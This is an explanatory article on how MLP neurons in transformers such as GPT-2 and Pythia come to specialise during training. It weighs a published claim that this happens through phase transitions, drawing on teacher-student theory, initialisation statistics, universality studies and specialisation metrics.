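# Neuron specialisation during transformer training and the phase-transition analogy

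## Neurons, training and the claim to be examined

Neuron specialisation is when the units of a neural network, which start training with random weights, develop different functions. In a trained language model, one unit might respond almost only to the word "blue", though no unit was this selective at the start of training. Physicists who study learning have long compared such changes to phase transitions, like the freezing of water, and in a few very simple networks they can calculate the transition. Transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, are far more complex, and it is much less clear what the comparison means for them.

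### What a neuron computes

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Inside a transformer, each position in the text has a vector, or list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of open models for research on training. The vector has 512 entries in the smallest of these models and 5,120 in the largest. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer adds the result of processing each position separately.

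"Neuron" means a unit of the MLP layer. Given an incoming vector x, the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in is a matrix with one row for each neuron, and W_out is a matrix with one column for each neuron. The two b's, called biases, are lists of numbers that don't depend on the input. φ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, while GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smoother version of ReLU. Training changes the W's and b's but not φ.

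A single neuron is one row of W_in (its input weights), one bias, and one column of W_out (its output weights). It multiplies each entry of x by the matching input weight, then sums the products and the bias. The sum is large when x points in the same direction as the input weights. Applying φ to the sum gives the neuron's activation, n. The layer then multiplies the output weights by n and adds the result to the residual stream.

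A toy neuron might have input weights (1, 1), no bias, output weights (0, 3) and ReLU for φ. If x is (2, −1), the sum is 1, the activation is 1, and the neuron adds (0, 3) to the stream. If x is (−2, 1), the sum is −1, ReLU makes it 0, and the neuron adds nothing. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus b_out.

The layer's output mixes thousands of neurons, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the standard reason for studying them individually. Since φ acts on each neuron's sum separately, the neurons are a natural set of axes for the space of activations, and a single neuron can represent something. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Even so, a neuron may not have one interpretable role, and researchers have found many that respond strongly to several unrelated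 things. Some newer models also use a different formula. Llama 3, for example, uses a gated version of the MLP layer, so results about GPT-2 and Pythia neurons don't automatically carry over to it.

### From random weights to a trained model

Before training, the software fills the weight matrices with random numbers, a step called random initialisation. Nobody assigns roles to neurons, and any differences between two neurons in a layer at this point are due to chance.

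Training uses a score called the loss. For language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 on every token, and untrained models start with a loss of about that size.

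In one training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text and averages the loss over all the tokens. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that average, and shifts each weight a little, roughly in the direction that lowers the average. No step specifies what a particular neuron should do. Pythia's training runs for 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is about 2.1 million tokens per batch and about 300 billion in total.

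A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a given step. Biderman and colleagues saved every Pythia model at step 0, with its random initial weights, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. That makes 154 checkpoints per model, which is why so many studies of training use Pythia. The spacing limits claims about suddenness, because late in training a change that took 5 steps and one that took 900 can both fall between two neighbouring checkpoints and look the same.

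Pythia also has only one training run for each model size on each of the two versions of the training data. The Pythia team estimated that 25 runs with different random starts would have cost around 10 million dollars. So researchers can't tell from Pythia alone which results occur in every training run and which depend on the particular starting weights.

To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers disable it and see how much the loss changes. This is ablation. The crude version sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation n with its average value n̄ over a reference set of text, and in the last layer of a model the effect is easy to write down. The final vector x becomes

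x + (n̄ − n) w_out

where w_out is the neuron's output weights. One consequence is easy to miss. If a neuron has the same activation on every input, then n equals n̄ everywhere and the ablation does nothing, however large the output weights are. Mean ablation therefore measures how much the model depends on the ups and downs of that neuron while all the others stay as they were. It gives no information about what sets the neuron off.

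### Networks with an answer key

Nobody knows which job a given neuron in a language model should learn, so it is hard to measure how close it has come to learning it. The teacher-student model avoids this problem by using an artificial task. A researcher feeds random inputs through a small network, the teacher, and records its outputs. A second network, the student, then trains on those input-output pairs.

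Goldt (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied teacher and student networks with a single layer of hidden neurons. The loss was the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, and training used each example only once. This set-up is simple enough for a set of differential equations to describe the whole course of training. Goldt proved that the description becomes exact as the number of input entries grows, whereas no comparable description exists for Pythia.

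*A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) uses a teacher with fixed random weights and a student with the same architecture. This guarantees at least one perfect solution, because a student with the teacher's weights will reproduce every output. It also makes specialisation measurable. The overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron is the inner product of their input weight vectors, each scaled to length one. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they line up. A student has specialised when each of its neurons overlaps much more with one teacher neuron than with the others.

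Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, study a simplified network that physicists call a committee machine, whose output is a scaled sum of the hidden neurons' activations. Unlike in the MLP formula, the output weights are fixed at one, so there is no W_out to learn. The network also has no attention or stacked layers, and its inputs are random noise rather than text. Most importantly, there is a predefined set of correct neurons for the student network to learn. Whether any such set exists for a transformer trained on language is an open question, and a result about committee machines can only suggest what to look for in a real model.

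### The claim and its four questions

In *Emergent Specialization* (May 2025), a study of GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu, Wang and Li claim that the last MLP layer develops from a "homogeneous initial state" into a "functionally differentiated architecture", in which a small group of neurons has an exceptionally strong effect on the prediction of rare tokens. They also claim that these neurons emerge "through distinct phase transitions during training".

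A reader could accept part of this and reject the rest, so it helps to split it into four questions.

1. Are the neurons alike at the start? They can't be identical, since their weights are random. "Homogeneous" could still mean that all the weights came from the same distribution, or that every neuron has about the same negligible effect on the loss.
2. Do they specialise? Any ranking of neurons by their effect has a top and a bottom, even a ranking of untrained neurons. A top group is therefore weak evidence, and one needs some measure of a neuron doing one job much more than others.
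3. Is the change abrupt? This depends partly on the plot. A rise that takes 5,000 steps is a cliff on a chart of all 143,000 steps and a gentle slope on a chart of the first 10,000.
4. Is it a phase transition in the physicist's sense? A phase transition is "not merely a steep curve", in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), and has to become sharp in an appropriate limit. By the definition in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), that limit is a very large system, and in a finite network the curve normally stays smooth.

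Abrupt changes and phase transitions are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A loss curve can drop steeply for reasons unrelated to phases. The committee machine of Afanah and Rosenow has a phase transition without a jump. Below a critical amount of training data, the student doesn't specialise at all, and above it, specialisation grows continuously from zero.

Their transition also occurs as the amount of data changes, not over training time. They describe the typical state of a network for a given amount of data, and say that the theory does not cover the detailed course of training. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) also distinguishes transitions in the amount of data from effects of the training process, then tries to connect the two in a simplified model. Liu, Wang and Li need such a connection before the physics applies to their claim, which concerns events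 during training.

### Three things called "phase"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "phase". In physics a phase is a state of matter, such as ice or liquid water, and by extension a state of a model. Afanah and Rosenow describe an unspecialised phase, in which all student neurons are statistically equivalent, and a specialised phase, in which each student neuron corresponds to its own teacher neuron.

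*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) applies this sense to a real model, Pythia-1.4B, with the training step in place of water's temperature. It tracks the share of the model's deep-layer states that fall in what it calls the "working phase". Between steps 256 and 512, that share jumps from almost zero to the vast majority. These are neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, so the jump could have taken anywhere from one step to all 256. The deep-layer states also fall in the working phase at step 0, before any learning. However, a second measured quantity has the value typical of the other phase at that step, and the paper attributes the match to coincidence.

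Elsewhere "phase" just means a stage of training, which need not have sharp boundaries. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that all their models' predictions come to follow the statistics of short word sequences, then of longer and longer ones. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) does set boundaries, where the pattern of activations changes substantially after a period of staying much the same.

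Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after 65,000 steps, when models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training data. But in their multiplication results for the 12-billion-parameter model, given four worked examples, the performance gap linked to term frequency rose fairly steadily. It was 13, 29, 47, 58, 72 and 76 points at six checkpoints 26,000 steps apart. A sudden change would be hard to see with checkpoints so far apart.

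Liu, Wang and Li mostly use "phase" to mean a section of a curve. They rank the neurons of the last layer by the effect of ablating them, plot effect against rank with both axes logarithmic, and divide the curve into three phases: a plateau, a straight line and a steep fall. The curve can be drawn from a single checkpoint, so a border between phases separates higher-ranked neurons from lower-ranked ones and does not mark a moment in training. Their "possible second-order phase transition" is at the border between the straight line and the steep fall. Across checkpoints, they write, the plateau "emerges progressively during training", which is hard to reconcile with distinct transitions. Four months later, in *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) studied the same kind of neurons again, called the three sections "regimes", and wrote that specialisation "emerges gradually".

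## In what sense neurons are alike at the start

Liu and colleagues' "homogeneous initial state" could mean that neurons start with identical weights, with different weights drawn from the same distribution, or with equal effects on the output. A newly initialised transformer fits some of these descriptions much better than others.

### Identical weights

Identical neurons would never specialise at all, and it takes only a few lines to see why. Suppose two neurons in a layer have the same input weights w, the same bias b and the same output weights v. For an input x, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output: a list of numbers, one for each entry of the output, giving how fast the loss would change if that entry rose. The gradients for either neuron are

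output weights: φ(w·x + b) g

bias: φ′(w·x + b) (v·g)

input weights: φ′(w·x + b) (v·g) x

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Both neurons get the same x and g, and w, b and v are equal by assumption. So a training step changes the two neurons by exactly the same amount. They are still identical afterwards, and the argument applies again at the next step. Optimisers that keep a running record of past gradients, as Adam does, make no difference, because the two records are identical too.

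The pair therefore acts as a single neuron with output weights 2v. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, study a network with two neurons, each of which computes a tanh curve (a smooth S shape). If the target is a sum of two tanh curves of different steepness and the neurons start out identical, the network can only produce one tanh curve throughout training, so it never fits the target. They also note that neurons that start out different can't become exactly identical in a finite time.

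Two neurons stay identical only if both their input weights and their output weights match. If only their input weights match, v·g differs between them, so their input weights get different updates and the neurons drift apart.

Very small amounts of noise can also separate identical neurons. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) built an image classifier with almost all of its weights set to zero, so that every feature in a layer started out the same. By default, the graphics chip they used adds numbers in an order that varies, and because computers round their results, the order slightly changes the sum. These rounding errors were enough to make the features differ, and the network reached 95.37% accuracy on a test with ten classes, almost the same as the 95.40% it reached from random initial weights, although some runs stayed at chance level for a while first.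 When they forced the chip to do its arithmetic in a fixed order, training failed, with 24.79% accuracy.

Language models never face this problem, because the chance that two neurons draw the same hundreds of random weights is practically zero.

### One distribution, very different neurons

Standard initialisation draws the input weights of every neuron in a layer independently from the same normal distribution. Nothing distinguishes one neuron from another before the draw, but the weights they receive have almost nothing in common.

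The overlap of two weight vectors a and b, a·b / (|a||b|), measures how similar their directions are. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 0) have an inner product of 2 and lengths of 1.41 and 2, so their overlap is 0.71.

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 entries and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Almost all random vectors with 768 entries have lengths within 8% of the average. The overlap between two of them is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. One layer contains 4.7 million pairs of neurons, and even the closest pair will typically have an overlap of only about 0.18. Neurons drawn from the same distribution therefore start with weight vectors of similar length but nearly perpendicular directions.

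The neurons do share permutation symmetry. The layer's output is a sum over neurons, so their order doesn't matter. If you swap two rows of W_in, along with the matching biases and the matching columns of W_out, the layer computes the same function. A layer of 3,072 neurons has about 10^9381 orderings, and all of them give the same model with the same loss.

The symmetry extends to training. If you shuffle the neurons of an untrained layer and then train on the same data, you get the same trained network, apart from rounding differences, with its neurons shuffled in the same way. The assignment of roles is arbitrary in the sense that, before the random weights are drawn, a neuron that responds to commas is as likely to end up at position 7 as at position 1,024.

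Permutation symmetry has a slightly different meaning in physicists' calculations. Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, study a small network that has two hidden units and learns from unlabelled data. They calculate the probability of every possible setting of the weights, given the data. The two units are interchangeable in this calculation when there is too little data, and can become distinguishable when there is enough. This symmetry is a property of a probability distribution over networks, not of the single network in a training run, whose neurons already differ at step 0.

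### The head start

If the neurons differ from the beginning, some must be better suited than others to any given role, and the difference is easy to calculate. The calculation starts with a fixed direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream. In a teacher-student model, this direction could be the input weights of one teacher neuron.

If a neuron's random input weights are scaled to length one, the squares of the 768 weights add up to 1, so the average square is 1/768. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so the neuron's overlap with the chosen direction behaves like any one of those weights and has a typical size of √(1/768), or about 0.036. The layer has 3,072 neurons, and the largest of that many draws from a bell curve is usually about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best-matching neuron therefore usually has an overlap of about 3.5 × 0.036, or 0.13, so before any training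 it matches the direction three or four times as well as a typical neuron does.

The lead over the nearest rivals is much smaller, typically about 0.01 over the runner-up. About four neurons in the layer will have overlaps above 0.108, which is three standard deviations. An overlap of 0.13 is also weak in absolute terms, since less than 2% of the neuron's squared length lies along the chosen direction. A neuron with this head start is therefore still far from specialised. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained small networks whose neurons specialised, then replaced the learned directions with random ones while keeping the lengths. At most 0.000025% of the active neurons then passed the main threshold for counting as specialised.

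Small leads can still matter because training can amplify them. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) estimate when specialisation begins in a large teacher-student model. Their calculation starts from the largest overlap between a student neuron and any teacher neuron. While the overlaps are still random, their formula gives roughly √(2 ln k / d) for k neurons and d inputs. For GPT-2 small, this is 0.145, slightly above the direct estimate because the formula is accurate only for very large networks.

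In a transformer, however, the directions don't stay fixed. The vectors that represent tokens are also random at step 0, and they change during training, as do the layers below the neuron. The neuron best placed for a direction at step 0 may therefore not be best placed when that direction starts to carry useful information.

### Equal effect on the output

An untrained language model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and disabling one neuron out of 3,072 hardly changes that. So every neuron's influence, the change in loss when its activation is fixed at its mean, should start close to zero. This is probably the most charitable reading of "homogeneous", though the influences will still differ slightly by chance.

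Influence can also miss some of what neurons do at this stage. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random sequences of tokens to untrained models and recorded which token got the highest probability for each sequence. In a small GPT-2-style model, one token came top 58.5 times as often as it would by chance. In a version with 1.2 billion parameters, the token that came top most often was 23,062 with one random seed (the number that fixes all the random draws) and 20,694 with another, at every sequence length they tried. A token can come top by a tiny margin, so these results are compatible with nearly even probabilities.

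Li and colleagues trace the bias partly to the MLP layers. GELU mostly removes negative numbers, so an untrained neuron's average activation is above zero, and the neuron pushes the residual stream slightly along its output weights whatever the text is. The sum of these pushes over thousands of neurons has a direction that depends only on the seed. Attention then strengthens the effect. Mean ablation keeps each neuron's average activation, so it also keeps this constant push. The bias is much weaker in some architectures. In a small LLaMA-style model, no token ranked first in more than 0.09% of sequences, while in the GPT-2-style models the most favoured token ranked first in 2.6% to 10.2%.

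Neurons also differ between layers at the start. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) looked for "expert" neurons, whose activations best identify a given concept, in a language model before and during training. In the untrained model, the first layer had the most of them, because an untrained model can only identify a concept by the words its examples share, and the first layer is closest to the words. The claim that neurons start out alike is therefore safest within a single layer.

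Neurons that compute the same function may still develop differently during training. Take two ReLU neurons with one input and no bias. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has 0.5 and 2. Both output x when x is positive and zero otherwise. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the product of the two weights changes at a rate proportional to the sum of their squares. This sum is 2 for the first neuron and 4.25 for the second, so the second learns about twice as fast. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that changing only these relative scales can determine whether several neurons share a feature or one neuron learns it alone.

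### The same roles in different neurons

If chance decides which neuron gets which role, retraining the same architecture from another seed should assign the roles to different neurons. It is less obvious whether the same roles should appear.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, at each of two sizes. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in each of the other models. The highest of tens of thousands of correlations will look good by chance, so they subtracted a baseline, which was the highest correlation after randomly mixing together the activations of the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its highest correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, averaged across the four other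 models.

In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons counted as universal. The share was about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and similar in Pythia-160M. The universal neurons tended to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time. They also usually had clear interpretations. One fired when the previous token contained a comma, another in medical text, and others on words starting with a particular letter.

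A few roles recur from run to run, but the large majority of neurons have no close counterpart in another run, even with the same architecture and data. Gurnee and colleagues say no threshold is principled, and the choice greatly affects the result. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small at three points in training. After 100,000 steps, 9.58% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 4.74% at 0.5 and 2.00% at 0.6. By 300,000 steps the figure at 0.5 had risen to 5.71%, and over 80% of neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show how the shared roles first appeared.

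Models that differ in more than their seed also share some neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons between Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, which come from different developers, and found that the set of matches became more stable as more text was used for matching.

Two models with few one-to-one neuron matches could still have learned the same features and divided them differently among their neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports something like this for the residual stream, in models ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M. Models trained from two seeds learned the same features, but the feature directions lined up only after a rotation of one model's space onto the other's. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so nothing pushes separate training runs toward the same directions. Neurons do have preferred axes,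 and permutation symmetry only allows for reordering them, so the scarcity of matching neurons is more surprising than the rotation.

### Do the initial weights predict the role?

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network of 512 neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each possible number, and any list of 23 weights can be written as a constant plus 11 waves of different frequencies. Every neuron's weights start as a mixture of all 11 waves, but by the end of training each neuron has only one. All 11 frequencies are still present across the network as a whole.

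In a simplified version of the network with small initial weights, the frequency that survives in a neuron is provably the one that begins with a large amplitude and a good match between the waves in the neuron's input and output weights. In principle, one could therefore work out each neuron's role from the initial weights before training started. The result relies on small initial weights because the neurons then hardly affect one another early in training.

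*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which a network of 100 neurons learned to tell whether the number of ones in 5 particular positions of a 50-bit string was odd or even. After training, the researchers kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their original random values and trained the five on their own. They did badly at first, so they hadn't been specialists at step 0. But they improved quickly, even with a different random seed for training, while the large majority of random groups of five didn't. Each neuron in this network started with only two non-zero input weights, which makes lucky and unlucky starts more distinct than they would be in a transformer.

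*Feature Purification* (2020) also gives theoretical support for this. It proves, for a simplified network with slightly more neurons than features, that every feature has at least one neuron whose starting weights favour that feature enough for the neuron to grow towards it, and that only a few neurons start with such weights.

The initial weights can also determine whether neurons specialise at all. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), Jarvis, Lee and colleagues chose the initial weights of teacher-student models so that a ReLU student specialised and a sigmoidal (S-shaped) student didn't. Goldt's 2019 work on such models had suggested that the activation function decides this, with sigmoidal networks specialising and ReLU networks not. In a network of two linear neurons, Jarvis and colleagues found that a neuron learns faster when its output weight is large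 compared with its input weights. If one neuron has a big enough advantage, it finishes learning before the other starts, leaving the slower neuron nothing to learn.

Other results suggest that the initial weights determine less of the outcome. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) finds that training builds on favourable spots in the initial weights, but describes the initial state as "just a basin", from which a network could end up with many different combinations of features.

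There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a language model's initial weights influence the roles its individual neurons take on, but the models needed for one exist. PolyPythias, a later collection, adds the repeated training runs that Pythia lacked. Some of its 160-million-parameter models started with the same weights as the original Pythia-160M but saw the training data in a different order, so neurons in these models can be compared with the original's by position. If neurons in the same position ended up with the same role much more often than expected by chance, the initial weights would be influencing those roles.

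*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the data orders of the models in the collection didn't match their documentation, and that one group labelled as having different initial weights had started with the same weights and data order as the original. By the end of training, the weights of these models were about as far from the original's as those of the models with a different data order. So in a real language model, the initial weights don't determine the final weights. They could still determine each neuron's role, because two neurons can do the same job with rather different weights.

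Li and colleagues could tell apart trained models that differed only in their random seed, because each model's initial bias towards certain tokens survived training. But this bias is a property of the whole model, so it can't show whether a particular neuron's role was already roughly set at the start.

### Where "homogeneous" is right

Liu and colleagues' phrase is accurate if it refers to distributions, because the weights of every neuron in a layer come from the same random procedure and no position in the layer is special. It is also roughly right about influence, since no neuron in an untrained model can change the loss much. It is wrong about the weights themselves, which are unrelated random vectors, and it is wrong if it implies that all the neurons are equally suited to every role.

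This affects how literally to take the physics analogy. In the calculation by Hou and colleagues, the units are exactly equivalent until there is enough data to break the symmetry. In a transformer, the symmetry is already broken at step 0, weakly and at random. An overlap of 0.13, where the typical value is 0.036, indicates the size of the break. If specialisation in a transformer looks sudden, the explanation has to cover how training turns these small initial differences into large ones.

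## What it means for a neuron to specialise

An untrained neuron with an overlap of 0.13 has a slight head start, and one that reaches 0.95 during training has clearly specialised in some sense. But researchers also call a neuron specialised when it responds to only one kind of input, when the network depends on it, or when they can say what it does. That makes four properties:

1. Alignment. The neuron's input weights point along one feature. Anyone who knows the feature's direction can check this from the weights alone.
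2. Monosemanticity. The neuron fires (has a large activation) on one kind of input and is quiet on the rest. This depends on the weights and the bias, and also on which inputs occur.
3. Influence. Fixing the neuron's activation at its mean changes the loss a lot. This depends on the rest of the network, which may or may not be able to do without the neuron.
4. Interpretability. A person can describe what the neuron does. This also depends on the person and their tools.

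These properties often occur together, which makes it easy to measure one and report another.

### Alignment and firing in a network with known clusters

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026) measures the first two properties separately, using artificial inputs for which the right answer is known. Each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the seventh number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 numbers are random, and only one of them, which depends on the cluster, affects the target. In cluster 7 the target is a fixed curve applied to the 32nd number, plus a little noise, while in cluster 8 it is a curve applied to the 33rd. The last 10 numbers never affect the target.

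The network has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. It is trained only on inputs and targets, with no cluster labels or other explicit indication that clusters exist.

Two directions matter for cluster c: its mean μ_c (the seventh entry, for cluster 7) and its predictive direction v_c (the 32nd entry). Both have length one. For a neuron with input weights w, the specialisation score for cluster c is

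S_c = √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / |w|

and the neuron's score S is the largest of its 25 values. S is 1 if all of the neuron's weight is on the two entries for one cluster. The researchers count a neuron as specialised if S is at least 0.9, which means that at least 81% of its squared length is on those two entries.

The monosemanticity score M uses activations instead of weights. If h is the neuron's activation and c is the cluster it has specialised in,

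M = (average of h² over cluster c) / (sum of the averages of h² over all 25 clusters)

A neuron that fires equally on every cluster has an M of 1/25, or 0.04, and a neuron that fires only on its own cluster has an M of 1.

A neuron can have a perfect S and a poor M. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on the seventh entry, a weight of 1 on the 32nd and no bias has an S of 1. But the 32nd entry varies just as much in the other 24 clusters, so the neuron fires on about half of their inputs, and M is only 0.14. If the weight on the seventh entry is changed to 3 and the bias to −3, S is still 1, but M rises to 0.98, because outside cluster 7 the neuron now fires only when the 32nd entry is about 3 or more, which is rare.

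Conversely, a neuron can get most of its activation energy (the averages of h² in the formula) from cluster 7 and still have a low S_7. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on the seventh entry and −1 on each of the other 24 entries that identify clusters. It responds to cluster 7 partly through the absence of the others, and about 89% of its activation energy comes from that cluster. But its weight vector has length 5 and a component of only 1 along the cluster's mean, so S_7 is 0.2.

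The trained networks produced both high and low values of M among specialised neurons, depending on the activation function. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated functions, which use two sets of input weights for each neuron. One sum goes through a nonlinear function and acts as a gate, and the neuron multiplies the result by the second sum. For these neurons, S is the lower of the scores for the two sets of weights. The researchers also left out neurons that the network hardly used, and kept the smallest group that accounted for 99.9% of the total importance. These are the averages over three runs:

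| Activation function | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialised, % of active | Mean M of specialised neurons | Specialised neurons with M above 0.5, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.95 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 |

About 77.7% of active neurons in the GELU network are specialised by weights, against 44.3% in the ReGLU network. ReGLU neurons are more specialised by firing, with a mean M of 0.95 against 0.44 for GELU. The two networks are fairly close when both criteria are required, with about 36% of active neurons qualifying for GELU and 42% for ReGLU. A likely reason for the high M of ReGLU neurons is that the gate can close on inputs from other clusters, whatever the second sum is. The criterion for S is also harder for ReGLU neurons to meet, because both sets of weights have to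 line up with the same cluster.

Percentages can also mislead. ReLU has the lowest share of specialised neurons but the highest number, about 610, because it uses nearly all the neurons in the layer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, where the directions for different clusters can overlap. The gap in S disappeared, with 74.6% of active GELU neurons and 75.3% of active ReGLU neurons specialised. The gap in M remained, at 0.66 for GELU and 0.985 for ReGLU. ReGLU neurons fired more selectively than GELU neurons in both experiments, but this isn't a general advantage of gating. With 50 clusters, mean M was 0.97 for ReLU neurons, which have no gate, and 0.66 for SwiGLU neurons, which have one.

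### What chance would produce, and what specialising is good for

Some neurons could score well by chance because each one's highest S is taken across 25 clusters. But when the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones, almost no neurons passed the 0.9 threshold, because a random direction spreads its length over many entries instead of putting nearly all of it on one cluster's pair. The high scores therefore come from the directions of the trained weights, not their sizes. For M, the baseline is a neuron that fires equally on all clusters, which scores 0.04. This baseline is easier to beat, since even the biasless neuron above scores 0.14.

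The study also compared the networks with kernel methods, which predict the target for a new input from similar training examples. One of these, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), learns a single set of input directions that affect the target and measures similarity mainly along them for all inputs. With one or two clusters, RFM did about as well as the neural networks. With more clusters, its advantage over a kernel method that learns no directions shrank, because nearly every direction matters in some cluster. The neural networks stayed ahead of both. Given enough training data, they came close to a version of RFM that was supplied with the true clusters and learned separate directions for each.

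The researchers also prove a version of this result. As the number of clusters K grows, the number of training examples a neural network needs grows only as a power of K, while for RFM no power of K is enough, even if it is given the exact directions that matter on average. The proof concerns the network that best fits the data under a limit on the size of its weights, which gradient training may not find. It therefore shows that specialised neurons can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but not that training always produces them.

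A second theorem covers training, but in a simpler setting with unlimited data and one cubic curve for all clusters. If the initial weights are small enough, every neuron lines up with a single cluster early in training, and its initial direction alone determines which one. Each cluster is equally likely, so the layer needs enough neurons to cover them all. By the theorem's formula, 196 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with at least 99% probability. The theorem guarantees only alignment and doesn't cover M. In the experiments, though, only about one in six active ReLU neurons specialised.

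### Influence and interpretability

Neurons in the ReLU network could also be influential without being aligned. Its 3,879 active neurons accounted for almost all the importance, and keeping only these neurons and refitting the output weights largely restored the network's performance. But 84% of them weren't specialised, so a search for aligned neurons would miss most of the neurons the network relied on.

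A neuron can also be selective without having much influence on the network's performance. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups. Some neurons responded to a single class, such as cats, so a person could easily say what they did, but deleting them made little difference to performance. One possible reason is redundancy. If ten neurons detect cats, the network can lose any one of them with little effect.

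Researchers at Facebook tested selectivity more directly by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised it during training. According to Synced's *Facebook AI Says Class Selectivity In Neurons May Impair DNN Performance* (2020), reducing selectivity did little harm and sometimes improved performance, while increasing it did significant harm. Specialisation helps in the clustered-data result, but that task suits specialists because each group of inputs has its own rule, whereas classes of photographs share many edges, textures and shapes. A high selectivity score is not by itself evidence of a better network in either case.

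Liu, Wang and Li pick out their rare-token neurons by influence, so the other three properties need separate evidence.

Neurons can become easier to interpret without changing. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he now classifies about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model as having one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The two figures may not use the same standard, but the model's weights were the same both times, so much of the difference must come from the tools and the criteria.

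### Copying a layer of Gemma

In the clustered experiment, the researchers knew which directions a neuron should align with. Nobody knows this for a language model, but the neurons of a trained layer can serve as the reference. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained a fresh MLP to copy a layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They then looked for the original neurons in the copy, using a similarity threshold of 0.7 for a match. This is a teacher-student experiment in which the teacher is part of a real language model.

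When the copy was as wide as the original, it recovered 72.6% of the neurons, even though its only task was to reproduce what the layer does. If many different sets of neurons could do this equally well, a fresh start should usually have led to one of the others. The result suggests that the layer's function largely determines its individual neurons, apart from their order.

Recovery fell to 28.2% when the copy had half as many neurons, 6.3% with a quarter and 0.9% with an eighth. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a single weight vector can't have a similarity above 0.707 with each of two perpendicular directions. At a threshold of 0.7, each new neuron can therefore match roughly one original, which limits recovery to about 50%, 25% and 12.5% at the three widths. The copies reached only 56%, 25% and 7% of those limits. They mostly learned different neurons, which may be blends or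 coarser versions of the originals.

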